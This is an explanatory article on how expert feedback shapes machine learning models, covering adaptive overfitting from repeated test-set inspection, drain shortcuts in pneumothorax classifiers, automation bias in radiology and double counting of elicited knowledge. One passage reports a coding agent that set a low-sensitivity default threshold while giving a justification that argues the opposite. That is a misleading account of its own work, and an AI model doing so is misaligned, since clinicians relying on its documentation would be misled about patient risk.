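# Expert feedback on machine learning models: how it can do harm, and how repeated inspection of test results causes overfitting

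## How experts' corrections reach a model, and what a test set is for

Expert feedback on a machine learning model is a subject specialist's judgement of what the model gets right and wrong. The specialist might be a radiologist or a lawyer. Teams ask for this feedback because the people who build models often can't judge the outputs themselves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, give the example of a classifier for medical records, whose developers have little of the medical knowledge needed to assess it and so may consult doctors. The work runs in a loop. The practitioner, meaning the person who builds the model, shows the expert a display, which can include predictions, explanations and test results. The expert replies with corrections, and the practitioner uses them to change the model.

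The loop can work well. In a 2016 experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, crowd workers looked at ten predictions of a text classifier, with scores for how much each word had mattered, and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of the three rounds. But the loop can also produce a worse model, or one that scores higher on the test set but is no better.

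In an invented example, a hospital team has built a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumothorax from a chest X-ray. Pneumothorax is a potentially life-threatening condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The team keeps 1,000 labelled films as a test set, and 100 of them show a pneumothorax. Once a month, three radiologists review the test films that the classifier got wrong, discuss why, and suggest fixes. The team makes the changes, scores the new version on the same 1,000 films, and keeps it if the score has gone up.

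*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) warns that a classifier like this may end up detecting the plastic tube used to treat a pneumothorax instead of the disease. Doctors put the tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. Many of the films labelled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives therefore show a patient who already has a drain, and drains can be prominent on a film.

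Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues showed how an expert can find this out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Labelling every pneumothorax in the test set confirmed the pattern. The model's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random diseased film above a random disease-free one, was 0.94 for the 80% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for the rest. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because most of the pneumothoraces were in patients whom doctors had already treated. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on a different dataset, 0.85 against 0.77. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026)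 found that a newer model still gave pneumothorax-free films in one dataset higher pneumothorax scores when they contained a drain.

The invented test set has the same make-up, with 80 pneumothoraces that have drains and 20 that don't. The classifier finds 72 of the 80 with drains but only 10 of the 20 without, and the patients without drains are the ones the hospital most needs to find.

### What a test score measures

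Practitioners divide their labelled films into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions, such as two network sizes or two alarm thresholds. The test set is for estimating how well the chosen version will do on new patients.

The word "validation" causes confusion in medicine. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, notes that AI developers often use it for tuning a model. In US device regulation, it means objective evidence that the device meets the requirements of its intended use. A radiologist and a machine learning practitioner could easily misunderstand each other about which films they may look at.

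Developers use separate sets because models overfit. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can fit chance details of its training films, so it scores higher on those films than on new ones. Choosing between versions causes a milder form of the same problem, because the version with the best validation score got it partly by luck. An unbiased estimate of performance on new films requires cases that were used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions.

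What the team really wants to know is the population score, the score the model would get on unlimited new cases of the same kind. Nobody can observe it. The test score estimates it, and for a model that the team settled on beforehand, the likely size of the error is easy to work out. If the model is right on a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent films, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

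At 90% accuracy on 1,000 films, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so the population score probably lies within about two points of the test score. The test score is much less precise for the patients who matter most, those with a pneumothorax but no drain. If the model finds 10 of the 20 cases, the standard error is 11 points, and a single film changes the result by five points.

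A test score estimates performance only on data of the same kind as the test data. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* cites an earlier result in which a chest X-ray model had an AUC of 0.87 on the dataset it came from and 0.74 on another. A good test score at one hospital is not an estimate for the next one, which is why the FDA draft recommends test data from sites other than those that supplied the development data.

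The arithmetic above holds only if the team chose the model without using the test films. Suppose the team builds ten equally good versions. Their test scores will still differ a little, and if the team keeps the top scorer, it has chosen partly for luck on these particular films, so that version's test score will be too high on average. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) attributes this to a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set, and uses an older name for it, "training on the testing data". The technical term is adaptive overfitting, which means that a test score exceeds the population score because earlier results on the same test set guided the choice of model. The FDA draft accordingly asks manufacturers to describe how they keep test data away from the development process.

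The invented team does the opposite every month. Its reason is understandable, since the radiologist in the 2019 study found the drain problem by going through errors.

### From a remark to a changed model

A radiologist's remark is not yet an instruction that a training program can follow. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, offer a scheme for the step in between. They start from what training does:

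$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a film, $y$ is its label and $D$ is the training set. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it; $\theta$ is one setting of them, and $\Theta$ is the set of all settings the practitioner allows. The loss function $L$ penalizes predictions that differ from the label. Training looks for the setting with the smallest total penalty, so a practitioner who wants a different model can change the data, the loss function or the allowed settings.

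The feedback itself comes at one of two levels. Observation feedback is about particular cases ("this film does show a pneumothorax"). Domain feedback is about the subject in general ("a drain is a treatment, not a sign of disease"). Chen and colleagues sort existing techniques into the six resulting combinations:

| | Change the data | Change the loss function | Change the permitted parameters |
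|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain feedback** | Transform or generate cases; label cases by a rule | Add a penalty for breaking a general constraint | Choose among models by some property; edit the model's weights directly |
| **Observation feedback** | Add, relabel or reweight cases | Add information about single cases, such as the cost of an error or the region that matters | Add or remove input features |

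At the monthly meeting, a radiologist looks at the ten missed films without drains and says, "It's finding the drain, not the air." This is domain feedback, and the practitioner can act on it in any of the three places.

The practitioner can change the data by reweighting the training films so that drains are equally common among patients with and without a pneumothorax. Detecting a drain then no longer helps the model predict the label. But the few pneumothorax films without a drain, including any that are mislabelled, now have a large influence on training.

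The practitioner can change the loss function by adding a term, so that $L' = L + \lambda R$. $R$ could be the gap in average predicted pneumothorax probability between disease-free films with a drain and those without one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the practitioner will give up for a smaller gap, and is normally chosen on the validation set.

To change the permitted parameters, the practitioner rules out every model whose output changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ when software edits the drain out of the film. In practice, the practitioner trains several candidates and discards those that fail. If $\varepsilon$ is strict, there may be no good model left.

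Chen and colleagues note that different updates can be interchangeable, even producing the same parameters. A practitioner can also combine them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like the invented one, with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, in the practitioner's place. A clinician warned the agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The dataset had no drain labels, so the agent proposed building a drain detector first, and the clinician agreed. The agent then changed the data by balancing the training films across the drain and pneumothorax groups. It also changed the loss function by adding adversarial training, which pushes the model to discard information that would let a second network tell whether a drain is present.

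The partial correlation between pneumothorax predictions and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07 on the internal test films. AUC on drain-free films improved in all five test cohorts compared with a model built without the clinician's advice, with the largest gain on films from Nagoya, from 0.701 to 0.898. These figures deserve more trust than the invented team's would, because Zhao and colleagues' agent had at most 30 rounds, kept a change only if it improved the model's score on a fixed validation measure, and never had access to the test set.

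Turning an expert's remark into a model update still takes interpretation. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and says of one input, "This factor usually has limited importance." They suggest that the practitioner could generate data in which the factor and the outcome are unrelated, or penalise the model for responding to the factor. Both go further than the lawyer, who did not say that the factor had no importance. An agent can also make mistakes at this step. The user guide that the agent wrote for Zhao and colleagues' pneumothorax model sets a default threshold that favours specificity (few false alarms) and finds only about 60% of cases. The agent justified this by saying that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false positive, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity.

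Some feedback also changes nothing. In the journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe that late in training a general rule may be fruitless if a large labelled dataset already implies it. They even say that, in some sense, expert feedback only helps when the expert cares about something beyond performance on cases like the training cases. The remark about drains meets this condition, because detecting drains works well on films from the archive but poorly on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

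### Two failures from one meeting

An expert may give a wrong correction after misreading a film or misjudging why the model failed, perhaps because the display was misleading. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that uninformed feedback can waste annotation effort and make the model worse.

A correction can also be right about the test cases but fail on new ones. This happens when the pattern the experts noticed is present in those 1,000 films only by chance.

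A single review at the invented hospital can produce both. The classifier gave a high probability of pneumothorax to a film labeled "no pneumothorax", so the film is counted as an error. A radiologist who can see that probability looks at the film and decides that the label is wrong. In fact the faint line on the film is a fold of skin, and the label was correct. The practitioner changes the label in the test set and, to be thorough, relabels similar films in the training set. The next version raises more false alarms over skin folds. The original error has also disappeared from the test results, but only because the team changed the label to match the classifier's output.

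Another radiologist correctly points out that six of the ten missed films came from the portable X-ray machine on the wards. The practitioner lowers the alarm threshold for portable films, and the classifier now catches four of the six. But suppose that 30% of the hospital's films come from that machine and that they are no harder to read than the rest. Six or more of ten misses would still come from it about one time in twenty by chance. Radiologists looking for an explanation will also consider other features, such as the patient's age, posture and ward. With twenty unrelated features, each as common as the portable machine, the chance that at least one of them is present in six or more of the misses is above 60%. Among new patients, only about three in ten misses will be portable films, so the lower threshold will catch about two of every ten misses, compared with four on the test set,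 and it will still cause extra false alarms on the wards.

The team scores the new version on the same 1,000 films, and its score rises. Part of the rise comes from the drain remark, which was correct and will help new patients, and part from the portable threshold, which will help them about half as much as it appears to. The relabelled film also raises the score a little, even though that change made the classifier worse. The team cannot separate these effects from the total, and next month it will choose more fixes by looking at the same films again. A sealed test set, meaning cases withheld from everyone who develops or selects the model, would give a fair score for the combined result. It would expose the skin-fold mistake only if it contained enough films with skin folds and whoever labelled them had not made the same mistake.

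## How what experts are shown changes the feedback they give

At the invented hospital, the practitioner decides which films the radiologists review, whether the classifier's probability appears beside each film, whether an explanation comes with it, and whether the radiologists have to correct the output or only judge it. Each of these choices can change the feedback, even if the radiologists and the model stay the same.

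### Which cases the expert sees

The monthly meeting covers only films that the classifier got wrong. This finds failures efficiently, but it doesn't show the experts how common a feature, such as use of the portable machine, is among the other films. The meeting also skips every film on which the classifier and the label are wrong in the same way, because those films count as correct.

Many teams use the model's output to choose which cases the expert sees. In active learning, software searches a large pool of unlabelled cases for those the model is least certain about. An expert labels them, and the practitioner retrains the model. This reduces the number of expensive labels needed, because a label on an uncertain case usually changes the model more than a label on an easy one. In explanatory active learning, the expert also sees the model's prediction for each selected case and an explanation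 of that prediction, and so gradually forms an impression of how good the model is.

An expert who sees only the cases the software selects can wrongly conclude that a classifier works well everywhere. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls this problem narrative bias. In its example, 941 blue and 100 red points lie on a plane, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid and blue points everywhere else. A classifier trained on about ten points recognises the red clusters that happen to be in its training data and confidently labels the others blue. It is uncertain only around the edges of the clusters it already recognises, so the software picks its next cases there, and the expert's labels make those edges more accurate. After a while the classifier gets the selected points right, with sensible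 explanations, and the expert concludes that it works everywhere, although it has found only a fraction of the red clusters.

At the hospital, the pneumothoraces without a drain could be like the undiscovered clusters. If the classifier gives them a probability of 3%, software that looks for films near the alarm threshold will never select them. The radiologists would spend their time on other films, such as those where the drain is hard to make out, and would see the classifier improve on those. Popordanoska and colleagues note that such confident mistakes are common when one class is rare, when the training data are a biased sample, or when the data change over time. Pneumothorax films from a hospital archive meet at least the first two conditions.

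Their remedy is to let the expert choose the cases. To know where to look, the expert gets a global explanation, meaning a summary of the whole model. The practitioner takes the classifier $f$ and fits a much simpler model $g$, such as a short list of rules, to imitate it on a large sample of cases $x'$:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{x'} \ell\bigl(f(x'), g(x')\bigr)$$

The function $\ell$ penalises disagreement between the two models. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so a good summary also reproduces the classifier's mistakes. A radiologist who reads the rule "no drain, therefore no pneumothorax" knows at once it is wrong and can find a film that contradicts it.

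In the experiment, the summary consisted of ten groups of points, each with a typical member and a predicted colour. A simulated user picked a group and supplied a misclassified point close to that group's typical member. By the time the pool had no misclassified points left, the classifier was as good as one trained on all the data. It improved with far fewer labels than with active learning, random selection, or a scheme in which the user alternated between red and blue points without seeing any explanation.

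Popordanoska and colleagues also varied how well the user understood the summary. If group $i$ contained $m_i$ errors, the simulated user picked it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta m_j}}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, the user picks groups at random. At $\theta = 1$, the user is about 150 times as likely to pick a group with ten errors as one with five, and at $\theta = 0.1$, only 1.6 times as likely. Both of these settings still gave a clear improvement.

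This is encouraging, but part of the advantage came from how the simulation was designed. After picking a group, the simulated user always went straight to a misclassified point in it. A radiologist would have to read films until they found one the model had misclassified. The summary may also be too coarse (ten groups cannot show 25 red clusters separately), and the expert may misread it. Even a good summary takes more computing and more of the expert's attention than an explanation of a single case. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and showing the summary only when the expert's labels no longer make much difference to the model.

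### Whether the model's prediction is visible

People's judgements shift towards values they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Medical researchers more often write about automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, and have measured it mostly in mammography.

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures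 were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

Experience helped, though the very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The study compared readers' accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong with their accuracy when it was right. Right advice may have raised accuracy above what the readers would have managed alone, so the figures don't establish that wrong advice halves an expert's accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice.

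In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. An eye tracker also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 against 0.47.

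False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did when shown three false AI marks. The aided reading always came second, so some of these changes could reflect a second look at the same cases. Still, the pattern is bad news for anyone collecting corrections, because the readers could dismiss a visible mark but were much less likely to find a cancer where the AI had marked nothing. The hospital's most dangerous errors are also unmarked cases, pneumothoraces without a drain that the classifier fails to flag.

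False alarms from an AI can mislead some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the contrast with the mammography results may be partly due to chance. It may also depend on the task.

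Having experts look at a case before they see the model's prediction may do little by itself to reduce the prediction's influence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports an experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, readers followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came after a first reading, they changed their minds to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). A first judgement is therefore useful as feedback only if the practitioner records it before the expert sees the model's answer and keeps it separate from any later revision.

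Experts' feedback also depends on which question they are asked. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents saw cancer risk estimates from a language model, some of which were wrong. The wrong estimates didn't significantly reduce the residents' accuracy in assigning BI-RADS categories, but they did reduce the accuracy of their recommendations for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, residents still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. This is a reason for teams that collect corrections to ask experts what the image shows, such as "Is there air outside the lung?", before asking "Should the classifier have raised an alarm?"

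Doctors can still help patients by following a model's correct suggestions. RSNA (2025) reports another eye-tracking study in which AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. But an expert who follows the model's output, right or wrong, tells a practitioner collecting feedback nothing new. If experts accept a third of the wrong outputs they review, as in the Milan experiment, the practitioner gets a third of the errors back marked as correct.

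### Whether an explanation comes with it

Showing experts an explanation of why a model made a prediction might help them reject the prediction when the reason is bad. The most common kind of explanation is a feature-attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. It scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, and displays the scores as highlighted words or coloured areas of an image.

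Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe how LIME, a widely used method, produces such a map. The software divides the input $x$ into components, such as the words of a document or the objects in a picture. It then creates many variants $x'$ in which some components are missing, and records the model's output $f(x')$ for each one. Finally it fits a simple weighted sum $g$ to those outputs:

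$$\min_{g} \sum_{x'} s(x, x')\,\bigl(f(x') - g(x')\bigr)^2, \qquad g(x') = b + \sum_j w_j\, z_j(x')$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if component $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The factor $s(x, x')$ gives more influence to variants that resemble the original. To keep the map readable, LIME allows only a few of the weights $w_j$ to be nonzero, and the expert sees the components with those weights.

The map thus describes $g$, which may differ from the model in ways that matter. Suppose a simple classifier raises an alarm (an output of 1) whenever a film shows a drain or air outside the lung. For a film with both, the output stays at 1 if either one is removed and falls to 0 if both are. If the four variants count equally, the best-fitting sum gives air and drain a weight of 0.5 each. Each appears to have contributed half, but removing the drain alone would change nothing. If the display has room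 for only one component, which of the two appears is a matter of chance. A radiologist who sees the air highlighted will conclude that the classifier relies on the right feature, and will not suspect that a drain alone would set off the alarm.

LIME's explanations also depend on which variants it happens to sample, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times and kept the components that came up most often. This makes the map steadier, but it can still be wrong about the model. Heatmaps on images also show where the important pixels are but not what the model detected there. If a patch at the edge of the lung is bright, the model could have detected the air or the drain that passes through it.

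Do people believe what explanations show them? Teso and Kersting put this to 17 students in an introductory course on deep learning. The students watched a supposed AI system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images over five rounds. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. There were three sessions with exactly the same images and the same predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. The second had explanations that settled on the two top corners from the fourth round on, and the third had explanations that never did. This table gives the share of students who answered yes to each question:

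| | No explanations | Explanations reach the correct rule | Explanations never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Teso and Kersting conclude that explanations steer trust appropriately. With 17 students, one answer changes a percentage by six points, but the drop in the last column is large. But the predictions did not change between sessions, so the explanations alone changed the students' opinions, and an explanation that misrepresents the model could presumably change them just as much. Correct explanations also made the students slightly less keen to test the system further.

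A trial with working clinicians had a less hopeful result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also got heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

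Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about two points between the biased models with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help a little, but they clearly didn't undo the damage. The biased models' heatmaps visibly highlighted the wrong part of the body, and some clinicians still followed the prediction.

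The Milan experiment seems to contradict this, because heatmaps there cut the rate at which readers followed wrong advice by about half, to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. That result deserves less weight because it comes from only six readers, who always did the heatmap session last, at least a month after the previous one. The errors were also of a different kind, because the researchers altered the recommendation rather than the model. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they may have alerted readers by conflicting with the altered recommendation. A real flaw in a model would affect both its prediction and its heatmap, so the two would not conflict in this way. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a third experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised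 their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding attribution maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Explanations in words could be even more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text from a language model makes an answer seem more certain than it should, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

All these experiments measured diagnoses or trust. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied corrections, which is closer to what a practitioner needs to know. Crowd workers reviewed a classifier that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". Some of them suggested three words per email that the classifier ought to rely on, and about half of these workers were shown an explanation, the three words that had most influenced it. Of the words suggested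 by people who had seen the explanation, 28% were words the classifier already favoured, against 21% for people who hadn't. So the explanation seems to have pulled the feedback slightly towards the model, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. Applying the suggestions raised accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, and the gains with and without explanations were within 0.2 points of each other. However, telling hockey from baseball needs no specialist, and people who already know the answer are probably harder to mislead.

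### Whether the expert has to correct anything

Correcting a model can also change what people think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 crowd workers the output of a supposed face detector in three rounds of 30 images. Everyone said whether each output was right, and half the participants also fixed the errors by deleting boxes that didn't contain a face and drawing boxes around missed faces. This half believed the system used their corrections to update itself between rounds, but the researchers had drawn every box by hand. Every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

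The people who made corrections gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved after their corrections. The researchers had expected trust to rise in that case. They attribute the result to the effort of fixing errors, which makes people remember errors better than the correct outputs they move past quickly. The effects were modest. Asking for corrections accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in how far the accuracy estimates were off, and 5% of the variation in trust.

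Smith-Renner and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who gave feedback on their weaker email classifier, which was right about three times in four, trusted it more and felt less frustrated than people who couldn't give any. Explanations, however, lowered trust. With a stronger classifier, about 94% accurate, people who were asked for important words but shown no explanation trusted it less than people who were neither asked for words nor shown an explanation.

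The two studies' findings may be more consistent than they look. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that their feedback would go into the model after the session, and 82% of those who gave feedback expected it to correctly classify an email that it had previously misclassified. Their trust may have been partly in the improved model they expected. When asked how well the weaker classifier worked, people who had suggested words rated it lower than people who had given no feedback, much as with the face detector.

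Neither study used experts, and I would expect a radiologist with years of experience to be less impressionable.

Even so, the effect could occur in the hospital's meetings, because the radiologists see only errors and put work into each one. They may underrate the classifier as a result, whereas experts in an active learning loop may overrate theirs. Neither impression is a sound basis for deciding whether a model is good enough.

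### Choosing a display

The most direct protection against anchoring is for the expert to judge each case before seeing the model's answer, and for the practitioner to store that judgement unchanged. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this when clinicians supply the reference for checking an AI judge, a model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria. This takes longer, because the expert looks at many cases twice, once to judge them and again to discuss what the model did. Experts will also make some mistakes in their first judgements that a correct prediction would have prevented. If experts have already seen the predictions, practitioners can instead correct for anchoring statistically, but this requires assumptions about how strongly the predictions swayed them.

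Showing experts random cases alongside the selected ones guards against narrative bias and shows how common a feature is. The random cases should include some on which the model and the label agree, since, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, both may be wrong in the same way. But a small random sample may contain no rare failures. The invented classifier misses a pneumothorax without a drain on about one film in a hundred. A random sample of 100 new films has a 37% chance of containing no such miss, and the team would need about 300 films to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Selected cases are better for finding failures, and random ones are for estimating how common those failures are, so the practitioner has to analyse the two groups separately.

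Explanations need a fidelity check to test whether they match the model's behaviour. For a summary of the whole model, the practitioner can count how often it agrees with the model on fresh cases. Even a summary that agrees on 95% of the hospital's films could be wrong about every pneumothorax without a drain, because those make up only 2%. For a heatmap, the practitioner can rerun the method to see whether the map is stable, then hide the highlighted area to see whether the prediction changes. In the air-or-drain example, hiding only the air or only the drain changes nothing, so the practitioner must hide both to find out what the classifier uses. With twenty areas there are more than a million combinations to hide, so software can test only some of them. A film with a patch missing is also unlike anything in the training set, so the model's output on it may mean little.

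Early in training, it can be better not to show experts explanations. Teso and Kersting note that a model's first explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw attention to irrelevant details, so they suggest showing explanations only after some rounds. The drawback is that the expert can't correct the model's bad reasons early, when they are most common.

A measured score on random cases is a safer overall verdict on the model than the opinion of people who have spent months correcting it. If the team also wants opinions, it can ask radiologists who took no part in the corrections, provided the hospital can spare them. The radiologists who did take part need to hear what happened to their corrections. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles for this kind of interaction, because people whose feedback is disregarded may stop giving it. A practitioner who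 checks corrections before using them can't promise to honour every one, but can explain each refusal, which takes up part of every meeting.

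## Separating what the expert knows from what the model showed them

An expert who has seen the model's estimate gives an answer that partly repeats it. If the practitioner then enters that answer as new evidence, the training data behind the estimate count twice, once directly and once through the expert. This is called double use of data, and it can make the model give too much weight to patterns that arose by chance.

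Suppose the hospital team also builds a simple model from 500 patient records to learn which recorded items help to predict a pneumothorax. The model estimates a probability of 0.80 that height helps. A radiologist with no opinion about height sees this figure and reasonably answers 0.80. This answer adds no information, but software that treats it as an independent opinion multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 from the records by another 4 to 1 from the radiologist, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the next display shows 0.94 and the radiologist agrees again, the probability rises above 0.99, still without any new information about height.

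*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem to showing people the training data or statistics computed from that data, asking for their feedback, and then entering the feedback as independent data. The same group's earlier paper, *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016), treated feedback as additional data in this way. The later paper's method still shows people the estimates but changes how the software uses their answers.

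### Dividing out the display

Daee and colleagues assume that the expert is rational in a simple sense, combining the displayed probability with their own knowledge by Bayes' theorem. Let $m$ be the displayed probability, $a$ the expert's answer, and $K$ the strength of the expert's own evidence, meaning how many times more likely that evidence would be if height mattered than if it didn't. If this evidence is independent of the training data once we know whether height matters, Bayes' theorem gives

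$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{m}{1-m} \times K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{a/(1-a)}{m/(1-m)}.$$

The practitioner knows $a$ and $m$, and can therefore work out $K$ and give the model only that.

If the model displays a probability of 0.80, its odds are 4. A radiologist who sees this and answers 0.90 is giving odds of 9, so their own evidence contributes a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. Multiplying the model's odds by 2.25 gives odds of 9, or a probability of 0.90. The naive update multiplies them by 9 instead, which gives a probability of 0.97.

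The naive update does worse with a radiologist who sees 0.80, thinks it is too high, and answers 0.60. The radiologist's stated odds are 1.5, so $K$ is 0.375, which is evidence against height, and the corrected probability is 0.60. The naive update counts any answer above 0.50 as support, so it raises the estimate to 0.86.

In both cases the corrected update just returns the expert's answer. The division matters when that answer has to be combined with something else. If three radiologists each see 0.80 and answer 0.90, and what they know is independent, the corrected probability is 0.98, while the naive one is 0.9997. In a model with many related items, evidence about height also changes the estimates for other items, such as weight, so the practitioner needs to know how strong that evidence is.

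### The study with product reviews

Daee and colleagues tried the correction on a model that predicts the star rating of a kitchen product from the text of an Amazon review. The model used 824 words and two-word phrases but had only 500 training reviews, so it could easily overfit. Another 4,649 reviews served as the test set. The team recruited 48 university students and researchers and excluded three who had skipped most of the questions or finished in under three minutes, leaving 45 for the analysis.

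Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant to the rating. For 22 people, each slider started at the model's estimate. For the other 23 it started at 0, and they never saw the estimates. The test error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars:

| Feedback used | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Estimates hidden, answers used as given | 1.749 |
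| Estimates shown, answers used as given | 1.744 |
| Estimates shown, answers corrected | 1.705 |

The total improvement is small, from a typical error of about 1.35 stars to 1.31. But the correction added more than 40% to the gain from raw feedback, and it lowered the error for all 22 participants. Raw feedback from people who had seen the estimates was also about as useful as feedback from people who hadn't. So double use of data wasted part of what the participants knew, but it didn't make the model worse than it was without feedback. These results come from one random split of the reviews, and a different set of 500 training reviews might have given a larger or smaller effect.

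The correction seems to have removed some of the participants' own knowledge along with the influence of the displayed estimates. It lowered the average correlation between their answers and those estimates from 0.46 to −0.017, which Daee and colleagues take as a sign of success. But the answers of people who never saw the estimates had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because people and model were both partly right about which words matter. If the correction had isolated what the participants knew, the correlation should have ended up near 0.33.

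The answers for single keywords show the same pattern. For "disappointed", the model's estimate was 0.99. People who saw it answered 0.96 on average, and people who didn't answered 0.85. By Bayes' theorem, someone who would have answered 0.85 unaided should answer above 0.99 after seeing the estimate. Because the average answer was instead slightly below 0.99, the formula gives $K \approx 0.24$, as if the participants had evidence that "disappointed" is irrelevant to a rating. For "recommend", the model's estimate was only 0.16, and people who didn't see it answered 0.84 on average. Bayes' theorem gives 0.50 for those who saw the estimate, but they answered 0.74. In both cases, participants gave the estimate less weight than the theorem requires. These are rough calculations from group averages, and near the end of a slider a tiny movement changes the odds a lot.

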